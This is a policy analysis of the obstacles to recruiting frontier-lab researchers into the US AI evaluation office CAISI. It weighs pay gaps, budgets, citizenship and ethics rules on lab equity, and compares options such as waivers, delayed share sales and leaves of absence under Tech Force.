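All this makes it harder to recruit people to work there. A candidate in autumn 2026 could not know who would direct the office or whether its work would have much influence. Transformer reported that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the government's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it seems to have tested the technology days before the company took it offline. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and researchers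 build their reputations on published work. The leaders whom Light and Thomas surveyed in 2001 viewed government service more favourably when they thought it would let them make a difference. Some people think the move towards the White House could help recruitment by giving the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

### How many people CAISI can afford

Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest comes from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread evenly over two years. ABC News gives the budget as $10 million, presumably leaving out the loan.

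The top salary in CAISI's recent job notices is $197,200. At that level, the office's whole $15 million would pay 76 people and leave nothing for pensions, health insurance, travel or the computing power that testing requires, so its real capacity must be well below that.

A lack of openings appears to limit recruitment at CAISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships) and states that each team "is not hiring at this time". The only opening it mentions is a research associateship run through the National Academies. CAISI may still recruit privately, and a new director could reopen hiring quickly. But without openings, even experts willing to sell their shares cannot join, so a change to the ethics rules that autumn would probably have added few staff or none.

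The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would raise the office's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the bill to provide. If that replaced the present $15 million, the extra $5 million would cover about 25 more salaries at the top rate, before any other costs. A draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

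The smaller bill would also write CAISI's duties into law for the first time. That would make the office harder for an administration to sideline or close, which could help recruitment in a way that money does not.

### Federal pay against lab pay

CAISI advertised a research scientist post in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, 2025). Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of each range is that year's general ceiling on federal salaries, so managers had almost no room to offer an exceptional candidate more.

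Lab pay is harder to estimate because so much of it comes as equity. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay* reports that Meta hired one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, on a package worth as much as $1.5 billion. The extreme packages that reach the news don't show what an ordinary evaluator or engineer gives up. Fortune (2026) describes a broader pattern of large cash packages at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and especially Meta. Google and Meta have also let researchers' equity vest faster, so some could cash it out within months.

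With faster vesting, a researcher considering a government job would leave less unvested equity behind, but she would hold more vested shares that an ethics office might tell her to sell. Any shares she has already sold no longer create a conflict.

Whether she would lose more from lower pay or from divestiture depends mainly on the size of her holding. If a lab pays her $1 million a year, including new equity grants, and CAISI would pay her $197,200, she gives up about $1.6 million in pay over two years. The table compares this with her expected loss from a forced sale at full price, if she thinks her lab shares will grow by 50% over the term and a replacement fund by 10%. All figures are before tax, and the lab pay is an assumption, not an average.

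| Vested lab shares | Pay given up over two years | Expected loss from the sale | Sale as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1.6 million | $0.2 million | 11% |
| $2 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | 33% |
| $10 million | $1.6 million | $4.0 million | 71% |

Someone with about $4 million of shares would lose as much from the lower salary as from having to sell the shares. The salary should matter far more to a recent hire with half a million dollars in equity, while an early employee might care little about it compared with the sale.

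Pay also matters to people whom divestiture rules don't affect, such as a start-up researcher with worthless options or a new graduate choosing between a lab and the government. Pay is therefore likely to deter more people than divestiture does, although divestiture may matter more to some of the most experienced.

### Citizenship, clearances and time to hire

Employment at CAISI requires US citizenship, which excludes the many researchers at American labs who are foreign nationals, whether or not they own shares. A recruit who owns stock can sell it or sometimes get a waiver, but a foreign national cannot become a citizen in time to take a particular job. The citizenship requirement is the strictest limit for the people it covers, but no published figure shows how many otherwise suitable candidates it rules out.

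Security clearances probably matter less for routine posts. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and a recent NIST notice for a research scientist on the applied systems team requires suitability for federal employment and a drug test but lists no clearance. Staff who work closely with intelligence agencies may well need one. Outside experts may too in the kind of emergency LawAI studied, when nobody can wait months for a background check.

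The same notice is rare evidence of how an ordinary recruit encounters the ethics rules. It requires her to file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting work and annually after that, but it does not mention selling shares. An applicant with a large holding in a lab might therefore leave her old job and start the new one before learning that she has to sell, unless she thinks to ask the ethics office first. This uncertainty could deter a cautious applicant even if the eventual decision would not have hurt her. The omission could also mean that many applicants never think about divestiture, in which case it cannot be what stops them from applying.

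Several other conditions in the notice could put off someone from a lab:

- The job may begin with a one-year trial. At the end of it, the employee must leave unless an official certifies in writing that keeping her serves the public interest.
- The appointment is temporary, though NIST can extend it for up to four years without a new competition.
- Candidates need a record of "high-quality, peer-reviewed research". Some people who have trained frontier models have published little, because their employers keep the work secret.
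- Education does not count towards the minimum qualifications, and reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé.

The trial year is the most serious of these limits for anyone who has to sell shares. They must sell at the start, and a year later they are dismissed by default.

NIST issued the notice under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for veterans. Agencies can use it for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The government has therefore formally recognised a shortage, but this doesn't show whether pay, shares or something else caused it. Even the quicker federal hiring routes take three to six months. A lab can make an offer much sooner, and a researcher with several offers may not wait. Unlike most federal offices, CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, which spares many lab employees a move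 to Washington.

### What changed while the ethics rules stayed the same

Applications for federal AI jobs rose during a hiring drive in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden. In 2025 roughly 20,000 technologists left the government, and the Trump administration later set up Tech Force to recruit new ones. Section 208 and the divestiture rules applied throughout, so they cannot explain why applications rose and then so many people left. More likely causes are factors that changed, such as the number of vacancies, job security and what the government wanted from its technical staff.

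This suggests that a government can recruit many more technologists than usual, or lose them quickly, without changing its ethics rules. The rules might still have reduced applications from AI labs in every year.

### Researchers who served or walked away from equity

CAISI has attracted at least one prominent researcher with a frontier lab background and kept him through a change of administration. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer described its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and run a nonprofit research group before he joined the government in 2024, and what he did with any OpenAI equity is not public. His case shows that someone with a lab background can take the job, but it doesn't establish whether he would have done so with a large, recent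 equity grant at stake.

Jacob Coxon gave up equity for a different reason. He left Anthropic in 2026 after four months because he was worried about AI safety, he told Axios in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any stock vests. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

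Coxon's case shows that some researchers will forgo equity when they care enough about something else. It is weak evidence on divestiture, because he did not leave for a government job and no ethics rule required him to give anything up. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which would still be a conflict of interest if he applied to CAISI to test frontier models.

### The comparison with UK AISI

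UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That gives it nearly twice as much money for each member of staff, some of which presumably goes on computing and outside research. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two funding ratios imply similar British budgets, about $90 million if CAISI's budget is $15 million and about $80 million if it is $10 million.

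The difference shows in UK AISI's output. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also has closer links to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025.

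UK AISI has also recruited from the labs, without matching their pay. Leung used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to direct research. In 2025 UK AISI advertised most technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range was worth about as much as the top salary at CAISI. The two institutes' staffing differs greatly despite this similar pay, which suggests that the salary ceiling alone does not explain why CAISI is small.

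Britain also restricts officials' shareholdings, so looser rules may not explain its success in recruiting. Under the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants must declare shareholdings that they could benefit through their official position, then follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell them. This resembles the American power to order a sale after an individual review. The main legal difference is the criminal penalty in section 208, which applies in the United States even when nobody has ordered a sale.

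Even if share rules had a large effect on recruitment, it would be hard to detect by comparing the two institutes, because they also differ in budget, political backing, stability of leadership and the pool of people they can hire. Google DeepMind is based in London, so its staff can join UK AISI without moving, and their equity is mostly in Alphabet, a listed company whose shares they can sell quickly. The share rules, any of these other differences, or a combination could explain the gap in staffing.

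A useful test would compare candidates for similar posts who faced different terms. UK AISI could count how many people with lab equity accepted offers before and after a change in its instructions on shares. If it is hiring, CAISI could compare candidates who held Anthropic stock before the company's listing with similar candidates after it, since the rules stayed the same but selling became much easier.

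### Which obstacles matter most?

The ranking below, for CAISI in late 2026, starts with the obstacles that demonstrably prevented appointments, followed by those that probably affect the most people. The lower half is a judgement, because nobody has published how many candidates refused an offer or why.

| Rank | Obstacle | Whom it affects | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lack of money and vacancies | Everyone | Strong: no team was hiring in September 2026 |
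| 2 | Political risk and unstable leadership | Everyone, and former Anthropic staff most | Strong for Burns; plausible for others |
| 3 | Citizenship | All foreign nationals | Certain as a rule, but the number excluded is unknown |
| 4 | Low pay | Nearly everyone from a lab | Good on the size of the gap, weak on how people respond |
| 5 | Divestiture | People with substantial lab equity | Weak: no known refusal at CAISI, and Burns reportedly gave up his equity |
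| 6 | Slow hiring and clearances | Most recruits, especially in an emergency | Moderate on the delays, weak on how many people they put off |

Divestiture would be a more important limit on recruitment if CAISI had money to hire and wanted a few senior people from private labs. A researcher with $10 million in OpenAI shares loses more by selling them than by spending two years on a federal salary, and may be unable to sell within 90 days. Divestiture would not limit recruitment of recent graduates or university researchers with no lab equity.

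## Can experts keep their shares or sell them later?

When a researcher is forced to sell her shares, most of what she loses is the growth she expects from them. That expected growth also creates her conflict of interest, so a remedy that lets her keep it usually leaves the conflict in place. She may also have to accept a discount if she sells private shares in a hurry, but she can avoid that loss without keeping any stake in her old lab's success.

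### A week of recusal

Suppose CAISI hires an evaluator who owns $2 million of shares in one of about five frontier labs. She keeps them and relies on recusal, so section 208 makes it a crime for her to work on particular matters that would affect their value. Her week might look like this:

| Day | Task | Does section 208 bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Test her old lab's unreleased model | Yes |
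| Tuesday | Test a rival lab's unreleased model | Possibly, depending on what the government does with the result |
| Wednesday | Draft a testing standard for frontier developers | Almost certainly |
| Thursday | Advise on export controls | Only if the question is narrow |
| Friday | Train new staff and study how much test scores vary by chance | No |

Monday's task directly involves her old lab, and a bad result could delay a release or discourage customers, so she has to leave it to colleagues, perhaps when they are busiest. MeriTalk reported that a June 2026 executive order asks AI companies to let the government test advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. CAISI could not postpone such a test until she had sold her shares.

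Tuesday's task is harder to classify. Her old lab is not a party, but its shares may rise if a rival does poorly. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a university researcher who reviews a company's heart device. The company also pays her university to help develop a kidney device, but she may do the review because nothing suggests that the review would affect that contract. Two frontier models are more closely linked than those devices because the labs compete for the same customers. The effect on her old lab is probably too remote to count if CAISI only sends the rival a list of flaws to fix, but her old lab could gain customers within days if officials might restrict the rival's model because of her findings.

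CAISI could ask former OpenAI staff to test Anthropic's models and former Anthropic staff to test OpenAI's. But staff who kept their shares would then gain from being too harsh on a rival instead of too lenient on their former employer.

The standard she would draft on Wednesday applies to about five companies, a class at least as identifiable as the meat packers in the regulation. Under the regulation, the US response to the invasion of an ally is too broad to be a particular matter, but a decision to seize a particular oil tanker is narrow enough. Similarly, on Thursday the evaluator could probably discuss whether export controls should be part of US policy towards China, but she probably could not help write a rule on exporting the weights of frontier models, which only a few labs produce.

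On the most generous reading she loses Monday and Wednesday, and on the strictest she loses every day but Friday. Tuesday matters most to an evaluator. If CAISI tests the five labs equally often, recusal removes a fifth of her testing work if she may still test rivals' models, and all of it if she may not. Since a wrong guess could be a crime, a cautious ethics official would probably tell her to stay out of doubtful cases.

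LawAI suggests that agencies add "ethical walls", which would keep conflicted experts away from certain information and decisions. A wall might reassure a lab that an expert with shares in its rival cannot see its secrets. But section 208 would still bar her from the same work, and in a small team that shares code and results, the wall could keep her from other work too.

### Waivers and the Sacks case

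A waiver could let her do some of this work if the official responsible for her appointment considers her shares too small an interest to influence how she does it. The agency consults the Office of Government Ethics but makes the decision itself.

Two waivers that the White House granted David Sacks in March 2025 show how widely officials can use this power. Sacks, the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Weiss (2025) reported that he and the firm sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. The holdings included Bitcoin and shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase, both easy to sell.

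Sacks's first waiver dealt mainly with crypto investments that were harder to sell. The Lever quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Under those terms, Sacks could help write rules for the whole industry but was not cleared to handle a case about one company he had invested in.

Senator Elizabeth Warren described the White House's reasoning in a letter to the ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks's remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments, and he was still selling three other holdings. The White House accepted that he could affect the value of what he kept, but considered it too small a part of his wealth to influence him.

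The second waiver concerned AI. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), the White House said Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might create a conflict. He was selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, among others. The newspaper still counted 449 stakes that Sacks held, directly or through Craft, in companies with ties to AI. The waiver classed 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. The White House said many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but conceded that many probably would in future.

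In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, an ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Warren doubted that the review was independent, because the President had recently fired the head of the ethics office. She also pointed out that the public could not check the White House's figures, since Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential. In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign.

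Sacks replied that the ethics office had approved the waivers and that selling had cost him a lot of money. The White House said he had stayed out of matters affecting his investments until he sold them or received a waiver. His claim about the cost is hard to check because, The New York Times found, his public filings gave neither the dates of his sales nor the value of his remaining stakes in crypto and AI companies. He left the post in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*.

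The White House's argument about proportions works better for a billionaire than for an engineer. For someone with $1 billion of investments, 3.8% is $38 million. The CAISI evaluator would need about $53 million of investments for her $2 million of lab shares to be only 3.8% of the total. If the shares are most of what she owns, an official who takes the legal test seriously could hardly grant her a waiver.

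Even if she got a waiver on the same terms as Sacks's crypto waiver, it would cover only general matters. She could draft the standard and advise on export rules, but she could not test her old lab's model. Such a waiver suits a policy adviser much better than an evaluator. It would also let her help write rules that could raise the value of her own shares, which is what Sacks's critics objected to.

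### A longer deadline

The simplest way to defer a sale is to extend the deadline. An official whose old lab won't let her sell her shares has a strong case for a hardship extension beyond the usual 90 days. That limit comes from a regulation, so the Office of Government Ethics could lengthen it for private shares without a new law. The official would stay recused until she sold.

In the earlier cost example, the researcher expected her $2 million of shares to grow by 50% over a two-year term and a replacement fund to grow by 10%. Selling at once at a 10% discount would cost her $1.02 million. Selling at full price after one year would reduce the cost to about $430,000, assuming steady growth.

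She saves $590,000. Of that, $220,000 comes from avoiding the discount, and the government can let her keep it without giving her a reason to favour the lab. The other $370,000 comes from a year of expected growth in the shares while she is in office, which gives her a reason to protect their value.

While the delay lasts, CAISI loses some of her work. The one-year limit on matters involving a former employer would apply even if she had sold everything, so the delay mainly adds the loss of her work on standards, along with any doubtful tests of rivals and export questions. Still, a year of these limits would take up half of a two-year post.

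A flexible deadline also lets her time the sale to her advantage. An evaluator might learn that a rival's next model is unusually strong and sell her shares before the public finds out. The agency could prevent this by setting a sale date or schedule before she sees any confidential results. Publishing the sale dates afterwards would let outsiders check the timing, which they could not do with Sacks's sales.

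### Waiting for a tender offer or a listing

A fixed sale date may be useless for private shares if nobody can buy them that day. An agency could instead grant the official a hardship extension until the next tender offer or stock-market listing. It could also let her keep the shares and recuse herself, if that left her enough work. Either option would spare her from selling at a heavy discount, or from choosing between breaking the company's rules and leaving the job.

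She might also gain much more than the discount. OpenAI's share price rose by about 38% between its staff sale in October 2025 and its funding round in March 2026. An official who missed the October sale and held $2 million of shares while waiting for the next one would have gained roughly $760,000. She could equally have lost money, but either way her wealth would have depended on the company while she worked for the government.

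A listing strengthens this incentive because so much depends on the share price over a short period. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described Anthropic preparing for a record listing as public reactions to AI grew more negative. A damaging government test result in those weeks might have lowered the price for every shareholder who planned to sell.

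Craft's 7.8% stake in BitGo, a crypto company, shows why critics would distrust this kind of deferral. The stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted a law on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price), which Congress passed in July 2025. BitGo advertised that its service fitted the new rules, and it filed for a stock-market listing that September, The New York Times reported. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Revolving Door Project records that Craft exited the investment in 2026. This doesn't show that Sacks acted to benefit BitGo, but an official who sells after a policy takes effect will face that suspicion.

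Waiting for a company event also gives the company some power over the official. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, how much stock to buy and whether former staff can take part. It could delay a sale while she was working on a standard it disliked, or she might fear that it would. An agency could reduce these risks by requiring her to commit in advance to sell all her shares at the first permitted opportunity. The agency would also need to set a deadline for her to sell, move to unrelated work or leave.

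### Fixing the price on entry

Another approach would fix the price of the shares up front but delay payment. When the researcher joins CAISI, her old lab signs a binding agreement to buy her shares for $2 million and pay her at the end of her two-year term. She receives $2 million even if the shares later double or halve in value.

Current law probably allows a researcher to do government AI work under an agreement that her old lab will pay her a fixed sum, although no rule deals with this specifically. The closest example in the Code of Federal Regulations is an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency whose former employer, a waste company, owes him a pension of $500 a month. He may assess the company's compliance with hazardous-waste rules because his work is unlikely to affect its ability or willingness to pay him. He must still consider whether a reasonable person would doubt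 his impartiality. A researcher whose old lab owes her $2 million is in a similar position if the lab is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the lab is a struggling start-up, a bad test result could stop her from getting paid, which would give her a conflict of interest.

Sacks's crypto waiver is a partial precedent. It was written on the expectation that the price of his interest in certain Sequoia funds would become fixed. Warren asked the ethics office whether that had happened or whether the price could still change, evidently because she thought the answer affected his conflict of interest.

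The agreement must remove the researcher's exposure to losses as well as gains, or it will be bad for both her and the government. Suppose she keeps shares worth $2 million and promises only to give any increase in value to charity. The shares have an even chance of growing to $5 million or shrinking to $1 million. She ends up with either $2 million or $1 million, so she still has a $1 million incentive to protect the lab from bad news. Her average result is $1.5 million, less than the $1.8 million she would get by selling at a 10% discount at the start.

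Fixing the price of her shares at full value removes most of the conflict but saves her less than a longer deadline would. If she receives $2 million after two years without interest, she has $1 million less than she expected from keeping the shares. That is only $20,000 better than selling immediately at a 10% discount. If the lab also pays interest equal to the 10% return on the replacement fund, her cost falls to $800,000. She would miss that $800,000 of growth under any arrangement that ended her stake in the lab.

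The easiest way to abuse such an agreement is through the price. A lab could offer a departing researcher $3 million for shares worth $2 million, disguising a gift to a future regulator as an ordinary purchase. An independent valuation would help, as would using the price from a recent sale to outside investors, adjusted for the type of share. The lab should also sign before the researcher takes office, because a favour granted afterwards could break the ban on outside pay for government work. If the lab will pay a fair price in cash immediately, an ordinary sale is simpler, so agreeing on a price in advance is useful mainly when the lab will buy later but not now.

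### Selling on promotion

An agency could let junior staff keep their shares and require a sale only when they move to a post with wider powers. Current law already allows this, because an agency's power to order a sale depends on the employee's duties. The Air Force example in the regulations involves such a promotion. The NIH's final 2005 rules applied fixed stock limits only to about 200 senior staff.

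This could be the cheapest form of deferral for the researcher, because she would never have to sell unless she was promoted. If CAISI promotes her after a year and she can sell at full price, her expected cost is $430,000, the same as with a one-year extension. But she might turn down the promotion, since a federal pay rise would be tiny compared with that amount. The staff with the most recent lab experience could therefore refuse to lead the office's teams.

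Rank is also a poor measure of influence in a testing office, where a junior evaluator who runs the tests may affect a lab more than a senior manager who reads a summary. Promotion rules therefore suit researchers whose first job is unrelated to their old lab, such as studying AI in agriculture.

Agencies and recruits could also design jobs to stay below the threshold. Warren's letter cites reports that the White House scaled back Sacks's role because he did not want to divest from Craft or take a full-time post that required Senate confirmation. He still had great influence over AI policy. A rule based on actual duties would be harder to evade than one based on titles, but ethics officials would need to keep checking what each person did.

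### LawAI's proposals and the pending bill

LawAI mainly proposes changing the terms on which experts serve. Its largest proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts whom the government would vet, clear and train before an emergency. They would keep their normal jobs and serve as special government employees when needed. The government could review their shares in advance and decide which emergencies each expert could work on.

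This would save time but would not remove the conflict. If thieves stole a model from a lab, the lab's employees would know it best, but section 208 would bar those who owned its shares from much of the response. Reservists from rival labs might gain from that lab's troubles. LawAI also wants employers to top up reservists' government pay as far as the law allows, including with continued equity. That would make service more affordable but increase reservists' stake in their employers.

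LawAI would handle some of these cases with waivers, which it expects agencies to decide one at a time. In an emergency, an agency could more easily justify a waiver for a reservist with a small holding than for one with millions of dollars in shares. The easier waiver test for advisory committee members would not help most reservists.

Contracting would let more experts keep their shares. According to LawAI, the conflict rules for federal employees generally do not apply to a contractor's staff. If CAISI hired a testing firm, an evaluator there who owned shares in a lab would not have to sell them. A suitable standing contract takes several months or more to set up, but the government can then order specific work within weeks, or a month or two at most.

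The contractor's evaluator would have the same motive to favour her old lab as a government employee with the same shares. CAISI would have to address that in the contract, for example by requiring her firm to disclose her holdings and assign her to other work. Contractors also cannot direct federal staff or make decisions reserved for the government. CAISI would need enough experts of its own to check the results, so it would still face the original problem of hiring them.

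The ethics bill that Warren and Representative Stansbury introduced in 2025 runs counter to some of these ideas. Most waivers would need the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics, which might have prevented or narrowed those given to Sacks. The bill would also apply standard ethics rules from the 61st day of service, which would hardly affect a reservist called up for six weeks but would affect one who served the full 130 days. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

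A part-time expert could reach the 61st day sooner than they expect. Under the current 130-day limit, the ethics office counts any day on which a special government employee receives pay or does more than minimal work, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). If the bill counted days the same way, an hour-long call about a test result could count as a full day.

The Office of Government Ethics could not easily exempt all lab equity. When it set the $50,000 limit for sector funds, it wrote in the Federal Register (2002) that a total exemption for all employees would be difficult because the law requires an exempted interest to be remote and inconsequential. Exempting millions of dollars of shares in one company would be harder still, so a general right to keep lab equity while working on frontier AI would probably require an act of Congress.

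### How the options compare

The table uses the same $2 million of shares, which are expected to grow 50% over a two-year term, compared with 10% for a replacement fund. Costs are before tax and exclude unvested equity. The final column is based on the evaluator's hypothetical week.

| Option | Cost to the expert | Remaining conflict | Work lost to recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate sale at a 10% discount | $1.02 million | None from the shares | Old lab's own matters for a year, unless authorised |
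| Keep the shares and use recusal | None | Full stake, but no work on matters affecting it | Two to four days a week for the whole term |
| Keep the shares with a waiver for general matters | None | Full stake while writing standards and rules | One or two days a week for the whole term |
| Sell at full price after one year, by extension or at a tender offer | $0.43 million | Full stake for one year | Two to four days a week for one year |
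| Fix the price on entry and receive payment after two years | $0.80 million with interest, $1 million without | Small risk that the lab does not pay | As for an immediate sale, if ethics officials accept the agreement |
| Sell on promotion after one year | $0.43 million, or nothing if never promoted | Full stake until promotion | Two to four days a week until promotion |
| Work for a contractor | None | Full stake, outside section 208 | None by law, but no government decisions |

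For an evaluator with private shares, the best compromise is probably to fix the price when she joins the government and pay her at the next tender offer. She could start most of her work at once, and the lab would not have to find the cash immediately. With interest, the agreement in the table saves her $220,000 compared with selling at a 10% discount, and $880,000 compared with selling at a 40% discount. Such an agreement would save former Anthropic staff almost nothing once their lock-ups end, because they will be able to sell at the market price.

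## Do leaves of absence for company staff solve the problem?

A researcher who takes leave from her lab instead of resigning still has a job to go back to, and she may be able to keep her shares and unvested stock units. Since December 2025 the US government has offered company staff these terms through US Tech Force, a recruitment programme led by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The terms remove most of the financial loss but increase the conflict of interest, because she remains the company's employee. Leave therefore works best for government jobs that have little to do with her employer.

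### Who joins Tech Force

OPM set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. Most are engineers and data scientists early in their careers, who apply through a public website. Partner companies can also nominate their own staff, mainly experienced managers who will lead teams of younger recruits. These managers take unpaid leave and draw a government salary.

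About 20 companies had signed up for Tech Force at its launch. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* reported that the total reached 37 in June 2026. They include OpenAI, xAI and Google's public-sector business, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*, so staff of some frontier labs can in principle take part.

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters at the launch that the managers would not have to sell their stock. But Section 208 still applies to them, and an agency can order an individual to sell. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026), a staff bulletin from CAISI's parent department, requires a detailed analysis of each company nominee's duties to make sure that she has no "unmanageable conflicts of interest", which in effect means the department fits her duties around the shares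 she holds.

The bulletin also tells applicants to contact the ethics office before their appointment, whereas the CAISI job notice asks for disclosure only after they start.

Public reports confirm that one company manager has joined Tech Force, though others may well have started since those reports. In March 2026 OPM was recruiting more than 100 company managers. By late May the first was about to start at OPM, and "15 plus" others were waiting for a suitable agency, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The manager at OPM had started by June, when FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* described the expected total as a "small number". In November Kupor said that about 500 engineers were working for agencies, half the original goal, according to Alder's *Scott Kupor says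 OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). He gave no separate figure for managers.

### Why outside pay was an obstacle

Because section 209 bars outside pay for government work, a company that keeps delivering stock to an employee while she works for an agency could appear to be topping up her federal salary. Both could face a fine or prison. OPM asked the Office of Legal Counsel about this in January 2026, a month after launching the programme. The office gave its approval orally on 4 February and explained its reasons in an opinion dated 3 March.

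The law forbids the stock only if it is compensation for the government work. The office looks for "an intentional, direct link" between the stock and the work, and weighs six factors to decide whether one exists. The table shows how the office applied these factors to OPM's hypothetical company. The last column applies them to a case the opinion did not consider, a frontier-lab employee who takes leave to test models at CAISI.

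| Factor | The company in the opinion | A lab employee on leave at CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between the agency and the company | A contract that is probably minor for both | Frequent, since CAISI tests the lab's models |
| The employee's power to help the company | Small: technical projects, no policymaking, and recusal | Large, unless she stays out of work that affects the lab |
| Whether the company says it is paying for government service | It states that it is not | The lab could state the same |
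| Signs of some other motive | The units reward past work and encourage her to stay | The same for old grants, doubtful for new ones |
| Whether people outside government get the same benefit | Yes, when they take other kinds of leave | Depends on the lab's record of granting leave |
| Whether the terms are unrelated to government service | Yes, the company set the schedule in December 2024 | Yes, if the lab set the schedule before she considered leaving |

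The opinion relies most on the history of the award. The company granted the units before anyone had discussed government service, and the only condition for vesting is that the employee stays employed. The units would vest the same way if she were working at the company or on parental leave.

Two earlier rulings supported this reasoning. In 1976 the office advised that a company could count an employee's year as a White House Fellow towards her seniority, which might earn her longer holidays later, but could not ordinarily give her several weeks' paid holiday for the year itself. In 2022 the office let a government official on leave from Stanford University keep a cheap mortgage, because the university gave that benefit to everyone on approved leave. The office acknowledged that vesting stock was a harder case than holidays, since an employee can easily turn stock into cash.

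A company's record of granting leave also matters. If it has let staff take leave to teach or help a start-up while their stock vested as usual, it evidently isn't paying people to join the government. If it has granted leave only for illness, family reasons and government service, that suggests some preference for government service, though the office no longer treats this as decisive. A company may adopt a special "civic leave" policy, but it must not give officials better benefits than it gives staff on comparable leave. OPM's example included up to 13 months of health insurance for people on civic leave, and the office warned that this could be a problem if other staff on leave did not get it.

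### What the employee keeps

In OPM's example, an employee received RSUs in December 2024 and began a twelve-month government term in January 2026. The units vest in twelve equal quarterly instalments over three years. Suppose she received 1,200 units and each share is worth $500 throughout.

| Year | Where she works | Instalments | Units that vest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Company | 4 | 400 | $200,000 |
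| 2026 | Government | 4 | 400 | $200,000 |
| 2027 | Company | 4 | 400 | $200,000 |

Four of the twelve instalments, or one third of the grant, vest while she is in government. If she had resigned in January 2026, she would have lost the remaining 800 units, worth $400,000. Because she took leave instead, she receives half of that during her term and the other half if she returns to the company and stays through 2027. If her term were two years, all 800 units would vest while she was an official.

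In this example, the employee's company stock vesting in a year is worth as much as her government salary at the top of the Tech Force range. None of the six factors concerns the amount, so the legal analysis would be much the same for an employee with a grant ten times as large, who could receive $2 million from her company during a year in government.

New grants are riskier. Many technology companies award more units at regular intervals, but the office warned that an award made during government service could sometimes create an unlawful link. It did not rule out every such award, since it had advised in 1976 that stock given purely for past work was acceptable. A cautious company would probably suspend new grants anyway. If the employee served for two years and missed a grant of 1,200 more units in December 2026, she would eventually be $600,000 worse off, even though all her old units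 had vested.

The office also advised companies to nominate staff only after making any discretionary grants. Otherwise a manager could receive an unusually large grant just before or after her nomination, which would look like a reward for entering government service.

A leave of absence is more generous to the researcher in the earlier cost example than any form of deferred sale. If she keeps her shares and continues to vest, she avoids the whole $2.02 million loss.

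### Does this work for frontier labs?

The opinion reduces the legal risk for companies like the one in OPM's example, which is large, publicly traded and sells many things to many customers. Alphabet fits that description well. Anthropic is now publicly traded too, but its business is much narrower. OpenAI is still private, and the opinion does not address start-ups. A company worth more than $1 trillion would not ordinarily be called a start-up, but OpenAI's lawyers could not assume that the opinion covers its staff.

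The form of the equity could matter too. The office saw no important difference between RSUs and options that vest only with time, so paying in options does not by itself exclude a lab. But the units in the example vest regardless of the company's performance. If a private lab's units vest only once the company goes public or is acquired, an ethics official would have to do a new analysis.

OPM's description of the recruits also fits its managers poorly. OPM told the office that the typical recruit would be young, fairly inexperienced and on a standard pay package. Recruits would typically work on separate technology projects at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the general federal pay scale, and would not make policy. Yet an OPM spokesperson said the opinion would probably apply mainly to the managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*.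 Managers are more likely than beginners to have negotiated special terms, and they may have more say over what an agency buys.

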